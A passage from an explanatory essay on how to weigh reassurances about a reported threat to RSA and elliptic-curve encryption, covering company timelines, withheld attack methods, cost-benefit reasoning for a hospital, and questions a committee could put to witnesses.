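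Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had better access. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as saying that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal". Prince told readers to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of encryption. He later softened his post, according to Postlethwaite. The briefing gives a listener a reason to believe something serious had happened, but Prince's advice doesn't prove which algorithms were at risk.

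The companies' behaviour may be more informative than their words. They brought their own moves to post-quantum encryption forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. That would be too slow if they expected attacks within weeks, unless they can't go any faster, and they would have little reason to hurry if they expected none for a decade. The new schedule fits best with a threat they think could arrive within a few years. But having publicly supported the government's call for speed, they could hardly have kept their old dates, and outsiders can't yet check whether they will meet the new ones. Britain kept its 2030 deadline, either because its experts are less worried or because a national timetable is harder to change.

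**Withheld methods.** Keeping the method secret is reasonable here, because publishing a working attack would help criminals, but it also makes the reassurance harder to check than an alarm would be. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about the July discoveries, explains that outsiders can easily verify a complete attack by running it, but experts must study the details to verify a modest speed-up. A company could prove that it had broken a cipher without revealing how, by unlocking messages that outsiders had encrypted, but it can't prove in the same way that nobody is able to break one.

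As the best available substitute, cryptographers from outside the companies and agencies could examine the findings in confidence and publish an estimate of what an attack would cost, without describing the method. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. These details would make reassurance more informative, because a cipher that survived a month of determined attack is safer than one that nobody tried to break.

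The right response to reassurance depends on the decision. A family that emptied its bank account would certainly take on a large risk of theft to avoid a small one, so "no immediate threat" is reason enough to leave the money in the bank. A hospital has to change its encryption eventually, so its *C* is only the extra cost of hurrying. If hurrying costs £200,000 and could prevent a £20 million loss, the hospital should hurry unless the chance of that loss is below 1%. The companies' statement doesn't show that the chance is that low, because they addressed the immediate threat and the hospital's records have to stay private for decades.

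### Questions for a hearing

A committee can put these questions to any witness, whether the witness is reassuring or alarming:

1. What exactly are you telling us will or won't happen, to whom, and by what date?
2. What probability did you write down before you heard the other witnesses?
3. What have you examined yourself, and what are you repeating from someone else?
4. If you were wrong, what would we be seeing now that we aren't?
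5. When did you last give the opposite answer about a similar danger, and what happened?
6. Which result, by which date, would change your estimate, and what would the new figure be?
7. What do you or your employer stand to gain if we believe you?
8. Who has checked this, who chose and paid them, and what were they unable to publish?
9. Which precaution should we drop or adopt because of your answer, and what will it cost if you are mistaken?
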